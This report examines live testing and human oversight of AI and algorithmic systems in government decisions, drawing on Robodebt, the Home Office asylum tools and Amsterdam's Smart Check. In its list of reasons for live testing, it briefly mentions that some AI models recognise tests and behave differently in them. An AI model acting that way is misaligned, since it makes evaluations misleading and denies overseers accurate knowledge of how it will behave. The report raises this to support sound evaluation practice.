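# Live testing and human decision-makers as requirements for AI in government decisions

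## How governments use AI to decide, and what the two requirements ask

Government agencies decide who receives a benefit, which family gets a visit from a child-protection worker, whether an asylum claim succeeds, and whose tax return gets a second look. Many agencies now use software for part of this work. A decision system is software, based on AI or a simpler algorithm, that makes or helps to make an official decision about a person or organisation. Laws and agencies' own rules often set two requirements for such systems. The agency must test the system under conditions as close as possible to real use, and a person must remain involved in the decision.

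In government, "AI" covers very different kinds of system. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) sorts them into five classes. In the simplest, programmers write every rule by hand, as they did for the software that works out eligibility for public benefits in Florida, Texas and California. Two further classes learn their rules from past data, and differ in whether an expert can inspect what the model has learned. The fourth class is general-purpose systems such as large language models, which an outside company usually trains and an agency adapts to its own task. The last class, agentic systems, can take a series of steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Scholars disagree about whether hand-written rules count as AI, but a bad rule, like a bad model, can produce wrong decisions for thousands of people.

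### What the software does in a case

The most limited use of AI is to summarise a file. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, has a tool that condenses the transcripts of asylum interviews. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) presents the tool as an aid for officials who spend much of their time reading these transcripts. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, says that officials cannot use the tool to decide a claim. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) warns that the tool can leave out a fact on which the claim depends, because it writes new text.

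Other systems score a risk. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a statistical model trained on old child-welfare records scores a family's risk of abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, and staff weigh the score when they choose which families to investigate. Amsterdam's Smart Check did something similar with welfare applications. A system may also recommend an action. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) gives the example of an algorithm that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, a recommendation the judge can follow or reject.

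Some systems make decisions, such as the automatic passport control at airports listed in the AI playbook of the UK Government (2025), where facial recognition takes over a task that border staff used to do. A few are beginning to act, carrying out steps as well as reaching conclusions. Estonia is rebuilding Bürokratt, once a hand-coded chatbot, around a language model that can query the state's databases to answer a citizen. The long-term plan is for Bürokratt to coordinate the AI agents of separate government bodies.

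These roles overlap. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists, among other uses, software that makes an interim assessment, guides an official through the relevant law, or automates part of the fact-finding. An official who signs a decision after software has selected the facts may have little left to decide, even if the official is formally the decision-maker.

That matters because officials who handle individual cases (caseworkers) have discretion, and the law often relies on their using it. Green, drawing on the political scientist Michael Lipsky, says that judges, police officers and social workers have to treat everybody alike by following rules but also respond to individual circumstances, and that doing more of one generally means doing less of the other. Algorithms appeal to governments partly because they limit discretion: they apply the same logic to every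 case, and in some studies they predict outcomes more accurately than officials do. But applying the same logic to every case can cause problems when a case arises that whoever wrote the rule did not foresee. Rystrøm and colleagues imagine a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone out of work for more than six months. The rule looks neutral but may exclude women who have been on maternity leave. A caseworker who hears the reason for the gap can at least raise it with someone, while software keeps applying the rule until somebody changes it.

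### Two kinds of error

Suppose a system gives each benefit claim a score from 0 to 100 to find claims that were overpaid. It can flag a correct claim as overpaid (a false positive) or miss an overpaid one (a false negative). The agency sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags a claim. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The number of each also depends on the base rate, the share of all claims that really are overpaid. The figures below are invented and cover 10,000 claims.

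| Threshold and base rate | Overpaid claims flagged | Overpaid claims missed (false negatives) | Correct claims flagged (false positives) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 60, 2% overpaid | 180 | 20 | 980 | 16% |
| Threshold 80, 2% overpaid | 120 | 80 | 196 | 38% |
| Threshold 60, 20% overpaid | 1,800 | 200 | 800 | 69% |

In the first row, the system catches nine in ten overpaid claims and wrongly flags one in ten correct claims. Five in six of the claims it flags are still correct, because correct claims outnumber overpaid ones by 49 to 1. Raising the threshold to 80 removes most of the false accusations but lets through four times as many overpayments. Calculation can't settle which row is better, so someone has to weigh the public money lost to missed overpayments against the harm false accusations do to claimants.

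The third row has the same system and threshold as the first. Only the mix of claims has changed, and now most flags are right. So an agency may learn little about one office or year from an accuracy figure measured in another. The table also shows a limit on human checking. If reviewers, who check a system's output, look only at flagged claims, they will never see the 20 overpaid claims that the system missed.

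### The two requirements

The first requirement is to test the system in live conditions before relying on it. Live conditions are the incoming cases, data, staff, workload and consequences of real use. This testing is meant to catch a system that does well on its builder's data but badly in the office, because the cases are different, staff misread the screen, or people do not answer the letters they are sent. New York City, for example, used a general-purpose language model in its MyCity chatbot to advise business owners without testing it enough on local law, and the chatbot wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues blame the temptation to trust a model's general competence instead of testing it on the specific task.

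The second requirement is that a person with the power to change the outcome considers the case. In its strictest form, called human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has approved it. The requirement is meant to prevent a wrong output, or a right output for the wrong sort of case, from reaching a member of the public with nobody in a position to notice it or answer for it afterwards.

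Neither requirement can easily replace the other. An agency can learn from a good test that the system will wrongly flag about 2% of correct claims, but not which ones. A caseworker might recognise one of these errors but, seeing one file at a time, never notice that they fall mostly on people with irregular earnings. The UK playbook puts both requirements under one principle, which says that officials should fully test a product before deployment and that people should validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. For tools such as chatbots, which have to respond immediately, the playbook allows human control at other stages. The US federal memorandum M-25-21 sets comparable conditions for high-impact uses.

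### Robodebt

The case that did most to make both requirements look necessary was an Australian scheme popularly known as Robodebt, which did not use AI. Australia's Department of Human Services ran it from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments from current and former welfare recipients. Its software followed rules that people had written and did not learn from data.

By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals employers reported for longer periods, often a whole year. The software's central rule was to divide that total evenly across the fortnights and compare the result with what the person had declared. A person might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose their job, and truthfully declare no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging would assign them A$1,000 in every fortnight, so they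 would appear to have left A$1,000 of pay undeclared in each of the thirteen fortnights they were unemployed.

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years, but staff had investigated discrepancies before raising debts. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, describes this older process. Matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and compliance officers investigated the 20,000 or so that looked riskiest. An officer first asked the recipient for payslips. If none came, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, and could average annual income only after trying every other way to find the real figures.

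Robodebt removed most of that and made recipients disprove the discrepancy themselves, online, for jobs they might have left five years earlier. If they did not respond, the software averaged their income, raised a debt and added a 10 per cent penalty. The department planned about 783,000 of these interventions for 2016–17. In terms of the table above, it had lowered the threshold nearly to its minimum, adding cases that its own ranking rated less likely to contain a real debt.

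The department did test the method to some extent. In 2015 it ran a two-stage pilot (a test limited in size and time in which the output affects real cases) covering 2,600 people, with staff doing the work by hand. From July 2015 staff processed another 100,000 cases using a manual version of the new method. The department released the online system to about 1,000 people in July 2016, opened it fully in September, and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week.

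A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, later found that the department had gone ahead without properly evaluating either the pilot or the manual phase. The finding is in the commission's overview, which the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length. Nobody had tested the screens on users, which was planned for 2017. The software sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name.

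The pilot's data would have been poor material even for a careful evaluation. Glenn noted that everyone who responded during the manual phase had spoken to a compliance officer, who could listen and make a judgement. The online system removed that officer, so the trial had tested a different process from the one the department launched. The pilot found that 69.6 per cent of interventions led to a debt, but that figure counts the debts the method raised and is weak evidence of how many people owed the money. The low response to the first letter was a clear warning. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact, and the commission thought it reasonable to expect from this that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

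In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Income averaging gave inaccurate results and broke the Social Security Act, as government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it might. The government refunded A$746 million to some 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission named the removal of the human element as a key factor in the harm.

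Live testing and a human decision-maker might not have prevented all this. During the manual phase, a person was involved in every case, but when recipients did not respond, that person averaged their income by hand because the instructions required it. Tests of usability or speed would not have made the method lawful. The commission's 57 recommendations include testing new programs with recipients in mind, a clear path to review, business rules open to independent experts, and a body to audit automated decisions. None would require a person to approve each automated decision.

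Outside scrutiny also had problems. In April 2017 Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information available to the department. Ministers cited this finding for years, but the commission's report later superseded it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during Glenn's investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet.

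There are four main positions on what governments should do about such systems. The first, which the UK playbook broadly takes, is to require both live testing and a human decision-maker. The second is Green's. After surveying 41 policies on human oversight, Green distrusts human reviewers and would instead regulate the institution, making an agency justify a system in writing, with evidence, and win public approval before using it. The third is to let a system that has tested well decide alone, and the fourth is to keep AI out of certain decisions however well it performs.

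## What counts as testing under live conditions

As happened with Robodebt, an agency can truthfully say that it tested a system on real people and still know little about how the system will work in use.

UK government guidance calls for realistic tests but does not specify how realistic they must be. In the testing framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, Boban (2025) tells public bodies to test AI in conditions that reflect its real use.

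The cases, data feed, staff and consequences in a test can each be real or artificial. The cases are real if they are the ones now coming in, in the same mix. Cases that are invented, chosen because they are clear, or five years old are all artificial to some degree. The data feed is real if the system receives each case's information as it would arrive in normal use, with blank fields and late payroll records, and if caseworkers receive the output unedited. An analyst who tidies the records first, or corrects the output before anyone uses it, makes the feed artificial.

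A test has real staff if ordinary caseworkers do the work with their usual caseload and deadlines. Volunteers with a free afternoon will probably check a summary more patiently than a caseworker with a weekly target. It has real consequences if the output can change what happens to somebody, and this affects how people behave. Claimants ignore letters or appeal against decisions, and caseworkers may treat a decision that counts differently from an exercise.

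So "close to live" is a matter of degree, and a test can be useful without being real in all four respects. Its usefulness depends on which one the agency leaves artificial. For example, old cases are fine for checking whether the software crashes, but they are a poor test of accuracy if the law has changed since.

### From back-test to monitoring

Agencies usually approach real use in steps. Amsterdam, for instance, tested Smart Check in three stages. A full sequence has six.

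| Step | Cases | Data feed | Staff | Consequences of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-test | Past | Stored records | None | None |
| Shadow run | Incoming | Live | None use the output | None |
| Parallel run | Incoming | Live | Officials decide without seeing the output | None |
| Pilot | Incoming, limited number | Usually live | A selected group | Real |
| Randomised or staggered rollout | Incoming, large number | Live | Some now, others later | Real |
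| Monitoring after launch | All | Live | All | Real |

In a back-test, the agency runs the system on closed cases with the recorded outcomes hidden, then compares its output with those outcomes. The test cases must not include any the system learned from, or the score will partly reflect memorization. Boban treats a model that gets 99 per cent right on its training data and 85 per cent on other cases as a red flag. A back-test costs little and harms nobody. The agency can repeat it at every threshold and count errors separately for men and women or for different nationalities. But it measures agreement with the records, which may be wrong, and it doesn't involve caseworkers or claimants.

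In a shadow run, the system processes each day's cases while staff decide them as before, and the agency stores the output where no caseworker can see it. Developers learn whether the payroll data arrives in time, whether the software can handle a busy Monday, and whether it flags 10 per cent of claims, as it did in the back-test, or 25 per cent. Accuracy takes longer to establish because the agency has to wait for outcomes. It will never learn some of them, because it can't find out whether a claim was overpaid unless someone investigates it.

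A parallel run adds a comparison with people. Officials decide the same incoming cases independently, and the agency looks at where they and the system disagree. Suppose they disagree on 80 claims in 1,000. To find out who was right, a senior official has to decide those 80 afresh without knowing which answer came from the software. The same official should redo some of the other 920, because people and software can make the same mistake. The agency then has error rates for the system alone and for its officials alone, but it still doesn't know what those officials will do once they see the system's output. They might adopt its errors, or override it when it is right.

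To find that out, the agency needs a pilot in which caseworkers use the output on real cases. Because the cases are real, the pilot also needs rules on consent and on when to stop. Pilots are often easier than ordinary work, since managers choose willing teams, developers are on hand to help, and everybody knows someone is watching. Pilots are also small. If a system makes a catastrophic error in one case in 1,000, there is about a three in four chance that no such error will occur in a pilot of 300 cases.

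A gradual rollout can be a much larger test at little extra cost. If the agency randomly chooses which offices get the system first, the offices still waiting show what would have happened without it. The test covers ordinary staff as well as enthusiasts, and it may last long enough to include appeals. It ends when the last office gets the system, so it can't detect a slow loss of skill over the following years.

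Monitoring detects changes that come later. Boban's measures include shifts in the incoming data, the number of incidents, and the override rate (the share of outputs that staff replace with a different decision). A high override rate, Boban notes, may mean that staff distrust the system or that it performs badly. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because it could come from an excellent system or from a poor one whose reviewers have stopped checking. To tell these explanations apart, the agency has to have experts work through a random sample of finished cases from the original evidence, and the sample has to include cases where staff accepted the output.

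Monitoring is especially necessary when another company runs the model. Open Rights Group, a digital-rights campaign group, points out in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that Microsoft's cloud service regularly updates and replaces versions of the language model in the Home Office's asylum tools. A test result may then describe a version that caseworkers no longer use. Boban's framework has teams retest after every change of this kind.

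### Why a comparison group is needed

Suppose an office handles claims 20 per cent faster in the six months after it gets a new tool. The tool may be the reason, but perhaps the agency also hired staff, or the claims were simpler. To find out, the agency has to compare the office's staff with similar staff who did the same work over the same months without the tool.

The best way to form the two groups is at random, because this makes them alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) asks evaluators to consider random allocation first. It notes that random allocation is easier with software than with new buildings, for example, because an agency can control exactly who has access and when. The evaluator can randomise who gets the tool, when they get it, or who receives training and encouragement to use it.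 If there are only a dozen officers, the evaluator can randomly choose which half will use the tool each day, or show its output for a random selection of cases. But officers who keep switching between working with and without the tool may get confused and behave differently from officers who always have it.

Where the agency can't randomise, it can compare how two groups changed. If one office cuts its average from 60 minutes a case to 45 after getting the tool, while another office without it goes from 60 to 52, the tool seems to have saved 7 minutes a case, not 15. This estimate is right only if the two offices would have changed by the same amount without the tool. The comparison also requires a record of how long cases took beforehand, which is why the guidance urges agencies to collect a baseline before launch.

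Even a randomised trial can mislead if it measures the wrong thing, as one of the guidance's invented examples illustrates. Half of the officers assessing grant applications use software that flags possible fraud. Each group handles about 20,000 applications. Officers with the software reject 10 per cent and the others 5 per cent, a difference of 1,000 applications. The share of rejections overturned on appeal is the same in both groups. According to the guidance, this suggests that the software did not lead officers to reject more legitimate applications.

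Officers using the software may wrongly reject more people even if appeals overturn the same share of rejections in both groups. Suppose officers reject 1,000 people without the software and 2,000 with it, and appeals overturn 4 per cent of rejections in each group. Then at least 40 people were wrongly rejected without the software and at least 80 with it. The equal rates show only that the extra rejections were about as reliable as the usual ones. The measure also leaves out anyone who was wrongly rejected and did not appeal. In Robodebt, most people did not respond to the first letter.

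Another of the guidance's examples has a better design. Civil servants write briefing notes for ministers, and a randomly chosen group uses a language model to summarise documents. Independent experts score the notes without knowing which ones involved the model. Evaluators also check a sample of the model's summaries for false statements and look for those statements in the finished notes. They can then count the model's errors and how many of them the user fails to catch.

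### The Home Office asylum pilots

Between May and December 2024, the Home Office piloted its summarisation tool for asylum interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and a chat-style search tool that finds and summarises the department's information about conditions in the applicant's country. The claims, the caseworkers and the decisions were all real, so by most ordinary standards this was live testing. The Home Office evaluation gives these figures:

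| | Summarisation tool | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |

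The 23-minute saving was 32 per cent, which implies that caseworkers without a summary spent about 72 minutes on a transcript. Both pilots had comparison groups, which is a strength. But the Home Office chose the units because they were available, the evaluation does not describe random allocation, and caseworkers reported their own times. In a parliamentary answer of 20 April 2026, Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, said the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods.

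The pilot's weakness was that technical specialists checked every summary before any caseworker saw it. They removed the 9 per cent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. So the pilot can't show how often a caseworker would notice a faulty summary. The 23 minutes also don't include the specialists' time. And if the removed summaries came mostly from long or confused interviews, the tool may have looked faster than it would on a full caseload.

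Removing the bad summaries was a reasonable way to protect applicants, who can be sent back to danger if they are wrongly refused. But the Home Office could have tested caseworkers' vigilance without putting anyone at risk. It could have mixed unfiltered summaries of already decided claims, some with known errors, into their normal work and counted how many errors they caught. Researchers in other fields have run similar trials of people working with software.

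The Home Office's evidence on this point came mostly from asking users. Of those surveyed, 23 per cent said they were not fully confident in the summaries that had passed the check. Critics and ministers have both quoted this figure, but it probably represents six people, since only 26 users replied. Only 42 per cent thought the summary gave them the right amount of information, and some complained that it had no references to the transcript. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, which made doubtful statements slower to check.

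None of the users interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people are poor judges of what has influenced them and cannot report omissions they did not notice. The Home Office also had a sample of decisions from both groups reviewed for quality. Similar shares of each group's decisions passed, and the reviewers linked none of the failures to the tool. This review is more objective than the interviews, but the evaluation does not give the sample's size, and specialists had already removed the worst summaries before the decisions were made.

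The policy search pilot had a larger comparison group and a higher survey response. Users said the tool gave enough information and references for 82 per cent of queries, and 79 per cent of those surveyed were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately. These figures too reflect users' opinions, and a caseworker who relies on a search tool to find the relevant passage may not know about one it missed.

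Critics focus on how a summary shapes a person's decision. Martha Dark of the campaign group Foxglove argues in Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* that even with a human in the loop, there is a clear risk if that person relies on an inaccurate summary. Alsherif and Deen add that caseworkers have no duty to check the output against its source. Ministers reply that caseworkers must still read all the evidence. Norris said in an answer of 28 April 2026 that quality checks include whether a caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim.

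Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, sees a contradiction here. The 23 minutes came out of the time spent reviewing transcripts, so in Illingworth's view the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. This may be too strong, since some users described the summary as a refresher, and people read a long document faster when they know what it is about. But caseworkers who skimmed or skipped pages would have saved the same time. The pilot had no way of distinguishing faster reading from skimming or skipping, though a test of what caseworkers remembered from the transcript might have done so.

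### What happened after the pilots

The Home Office's own evaluation recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring them closely in the early stages, and evaluating them fully after deployment. The department gave the policy search tool to all asylum caseworkers from July 2025. The summarisation tool's start date is less clear. On 13 April 2026, Norris said that it was due to follow that month. The answer of 20 April describes both tools as in use, but also states that the summarisation tool had not yet been rolled out operationally. Two answers dated 28 April also conflict. According to one, the tool had become operational the day before, but in the other Norris said that it was "not yet fully operational". Perhaps the rollout was under way that week. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, states that all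 asylum caseworkers began using the tool in April.

After the launch, Home Office specialists no longer checked every summary. Between April and July they checked 203, and 45 of them (22 per cent) failed. Summaries that failed or raised concerns went to a second review, where 30 of 56 failed. *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report by the Electronic Immigration Network, gives the group's conclusion that 22 per cent of the sample was unfit for use at the first review and 15 per cent at the second, both well above the pilot's 9 per cent.

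The comparison is not exact because the standards differ. In the pilot, a summary could be removed for missing information alone. Illingworth found that under the newer marking scheme, a summary fails if specialists judge it useless for getting to know the case or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it omits the most important facts, but a summary can't fail on that score. The new standard is therefore looser about omissions and stricter about usefulness. The Home Office's method for picking the 203 is also unknown. If it picked them at random, 22 per cent is clearly worse than the pilot, but chance might explain some of the gap between 15 and 9 per cent.

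Open Rights Group also objects that the 203 cases were only about 0.3 per cent of an estimated 70,000. This matters less than it sounds for estimating the error rate, because precision depends mainly on sample size and hardly at all on the share of cases covered. A random sample of 203 is enough to place the overall failure rate within about six percentage points. It is far too small to show whether the tool does worse with particular languages or nationalities, which the pilot also left open.

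For applicants, 0.3 per cent is very little protection. In the pilot, specialists stopped faulty summaries from reaching caseworkers, but after the launch caseworkers had to catch them. If the estimate of 70,000 cases is right, each case had a summary and the sample was typical, between 10,000 and 16,000 faulty summaries reached caseworkers in four months. According to Illingworth, the inbox for reporting problems received seven reports in that time. Many caseworkers may have noticed an error, relied on the transcript and not reported it, so the number of reports isn't enough to tell whether caseworkers notice faulty summaries, though it is no reassurance that they do.

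The policy search tool now gets less checking than before. Norris told Parliament twice in April 2026 that expert testing of it was continuing. EIN reports that by August the new minister, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

There is also no good evidence on whether the tools have made the asylum system faster. Open Rights Group found that the average number of initial decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29 per cent longer. These figures are at odds with ministers' promises of efficiency, but they don't show that the tools slowed decisions, because staffing and the mix of claims may also have changed. Launching the summarisation tool in stages, with some units waiting until the autumn, could have largely settled the question.

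As of late October 2026, both tools were in use and the Home Office had not published an evaluation of either since the pilots. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the department said it regularly monitors performance and will publish updated evaluations. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing what to inspect in 2027, but would not confirm whether the tools were under consideration.

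## Why good results on past cases are not enough

An agency with a good back-test knows how its system would have handled cases whose outcomes are already on record. The argument for testing again under live conditions, which takes longer and can affect real people, rests on four claims:

1. Past cases differ from incoming ones. A different share of them contain a real problem, officials may have judged them wrongly, and the records leave many other cases out.
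2. Staff and applicants change their behaviour once a system is in use.
3. Some AI models recognise tests and behave differently in them.
4. Faults found after a full launch cost more than faults found in a test.

The claim about cost matters because, if it were false, an agency could launch immediately and fix whatever went wrong. The other claims don't all have to be true. For example, a back-test could mislead because the cases had changed, even if everyone behaved as before. Much of the evidence comes from one Dutch city.

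### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to screen welfare applications. At the time, a caseworker reviewed each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser's figures reported in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find wrongdoing in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

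The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports later analysed the model with the city's help and described it in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided features such as postcodes that can stand in for ethnicity. They also chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to individual features, so the later problems were not caused by opaque scoring.

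The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then tried it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city also measured which groups its own caseworkers had wrongly flagged, a comparison agencies rarely make before launch.

Amsterdam had decided that a fair system would wrongly flag the same share of every group, and the model did not meet that standard. It was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, had wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

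Other measures of fairness give a different picture of the same model:

| Original model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

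Dutch applicants were worse off by the last measure, because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. When two groups differ in how often there is something to investigate, narrowing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose its measure to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly.

To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Among past applicants labeled "investigation worthy", it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among applicants without the label, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and the label in the data, and then in the retrained model. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the city had not examined the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which grew.

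By early 2023, internal tests had shown the model to be 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry for Smart Check in the public Algorithm Register, states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The pilot ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's entry. The model screened nearly 1,600 incoming applications, and its flags could now lead to real investigations. The bias reversed, with the model 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men and wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others. Investigations increased, but the chance that one would find something barely changed. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project, and the city council agreed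 the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### A different mix of cases

Smart Check was trained on past investigations, and caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate. More than half of these cases were therefore labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in ordinary screening. A difference this large can make a system that did well on past cases fail in live use.

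Suppose a model catches 80 per cent of the applications that need investigating and wrongly flags 25 per cent of the rest. These rates are illustrative and are not Smart Check's. If b is the base rate, then:

share of flags that are right = 0.80b ÷ (0.80b + 0.25(1 − b))

For 10,000 applications, the results at three base rates are:

| | 50% need investigating | 7% need investigating | 3% need investigating |
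|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 4,000 | 560 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,250 | 2,325 | 2,425 |
| Share of flags that are right | 76% | 19% | 9% |

The columns differ only in their mix of applications, but at a base rate of 7 per cent, about four in five flags are wrong.

The table includes a 3 per cent column because Amsterdam's true base rate is uncertain. The 7 per cent figure is the share of applications that caseworkers flagged, often mistakenly. The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, told the city that only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Honest mistakes and problems that caseworkers missed would make the true rate higher than 3 per cent.

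An agency that knows its base rate can correct for it by reweighting past cases, but bad labels are harder to correct. In Amsterdam the label recorded an official's judgement, which the city admitted was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, warned that a model trained on such records reproduces historic biases. If investigators were too quick to find fault with one ethnic group, the model will repeat their mistake and the back-test will count it as a correct prediction. Reweighting also cannot add people who were never investigated, because it only changes how much each recorded case counts.

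If a team finds a bias in a set of past applications and adjusts the model until it passes a test on the same set, the correction may fail on new applications. This may partly explain why the bias reversed in Amsterdam, though nobody has established the cause.

Systems with similarly good overall scores can also treat many individual cases differently. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used eight set-ups of the same language model to sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2 to 70.3 per cent, but their labels differed on 24.3 per cent of the questions. When Yorke left out those questions, the accuracy of one set-up rose from 69.6 to 79.0 per cent, although its answers had not changed. An agency that drops awkward cases from its back-test can overstate a system's accuracy in the same way. Yorke also cites work by D'Amour and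 colleagues showing that models with similarly strong test results can behave differently in deployment, and a back-test can't show an agency which of these models it has picked.

### Objections to the Amsterdam evidence

One pilot of one model is weak evidence for a general rule, and accounts of this pilot conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased, accuracy barely improved and the bias reversed.

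The disagreement is hard to settle because the pilot had no proper comparison group. Lighthouse Reports' analysis states that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two, but the Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing each application at the same time. These accounts could both be true, because in the process the Algorithm Register describes, staff handled every application, but only after the model had labelled it. Someone who already knows the label can't judge the application independently.

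The city had earlier figures on caseworkers, but they came from different applicants in different months. It could have made a fair comparison by sending a random half of the pilot's applications through the old process. Without that comparison, the pilot gives stronger evidence that the model did worse than in its earlier tests than that it did worse than caseworkers. That difference matters because stopping the project meant returning to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, objected that returning to the old process was also a decision.

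The pilot was also small. If half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of them, that would be 80 men. A rate 22 per cent higher among the women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, chance would produce a relative gap at least this large only about one time in thirty.

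At the lower rate, the city would have needed roughly 3,200 men and 3,200 women for a four in five chance of detecting a real gap of this size. That is four times as many applications as the pilot covered, or about a year's worth if the pilot's 1,600 arrived in three months. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months. Small numbers may also have affected the earlier test, so the reweighting's apparent success could have been partly luck.

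Lighthouse Reports' analysis suggests that the threshold was too low, which would explain many of the extra investigations. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56 per cent chance of a real problem in training data where half of the cases had one. Among applications where only 7 per cent have a problem, the same score means a chance of about 9 per cent. To flag only applications that were more likely than not to have a problem, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.93.

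A bad threshold is easy to fix, and the city didn't need to investigate anybody to find it. In a shadow run, where the output affects nobody, the excess of flags would have been obvious within weeks, which is a good reason to run harmless live tests before a pilot. But the ease of finding and fixing the threshold is a weak defense of the back-test, because the difference between the training data and real applicants caused the problem.

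The change in base rate probably doesn't explain the reversed bias either. The fairness figures for the original model imply that 53 per cent of Dutch applicants in those data, but only 40 per cent of the others, had nothing to investigate. A model that wrongly flags the same share of all applicants in each group must therefore flag innocent non-Dutch applicants about 30 per cent more often than innocent Dutch ones. Among incoming applications, where most people in both groups have nothing to investigate, that model should have treated non-Dutch applicants worse, but in the pilot Dutch applicants fared worse. Chance could explain this, and so could a change in who applied or in how investigators judged the flags.

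Finally, the three-month summer pilot was too short to reveal slow changes, such as caseworkers losing the habit of screening applications themselves. But it was long enough to reveal Smart Check's faults, which appeared almost at once.

### How staff and applicants respond

Every case in a back-test is already closed, so nobody acts on the model's output. In the Smart Check pilot, an enforcement official first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation. A colleague investigated it, and someone in another department made the final decision. Other officials handled the applications the model had not flagged and could still refer them for investigation.

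The label might have influenced any of these people. Officials may search harder for a problem when they know that software flagged an application, and may stop looking when it didn't. The city wrote instructions and trained staff to prevent automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An agency can learn whether such training works only by watching staff use the system.

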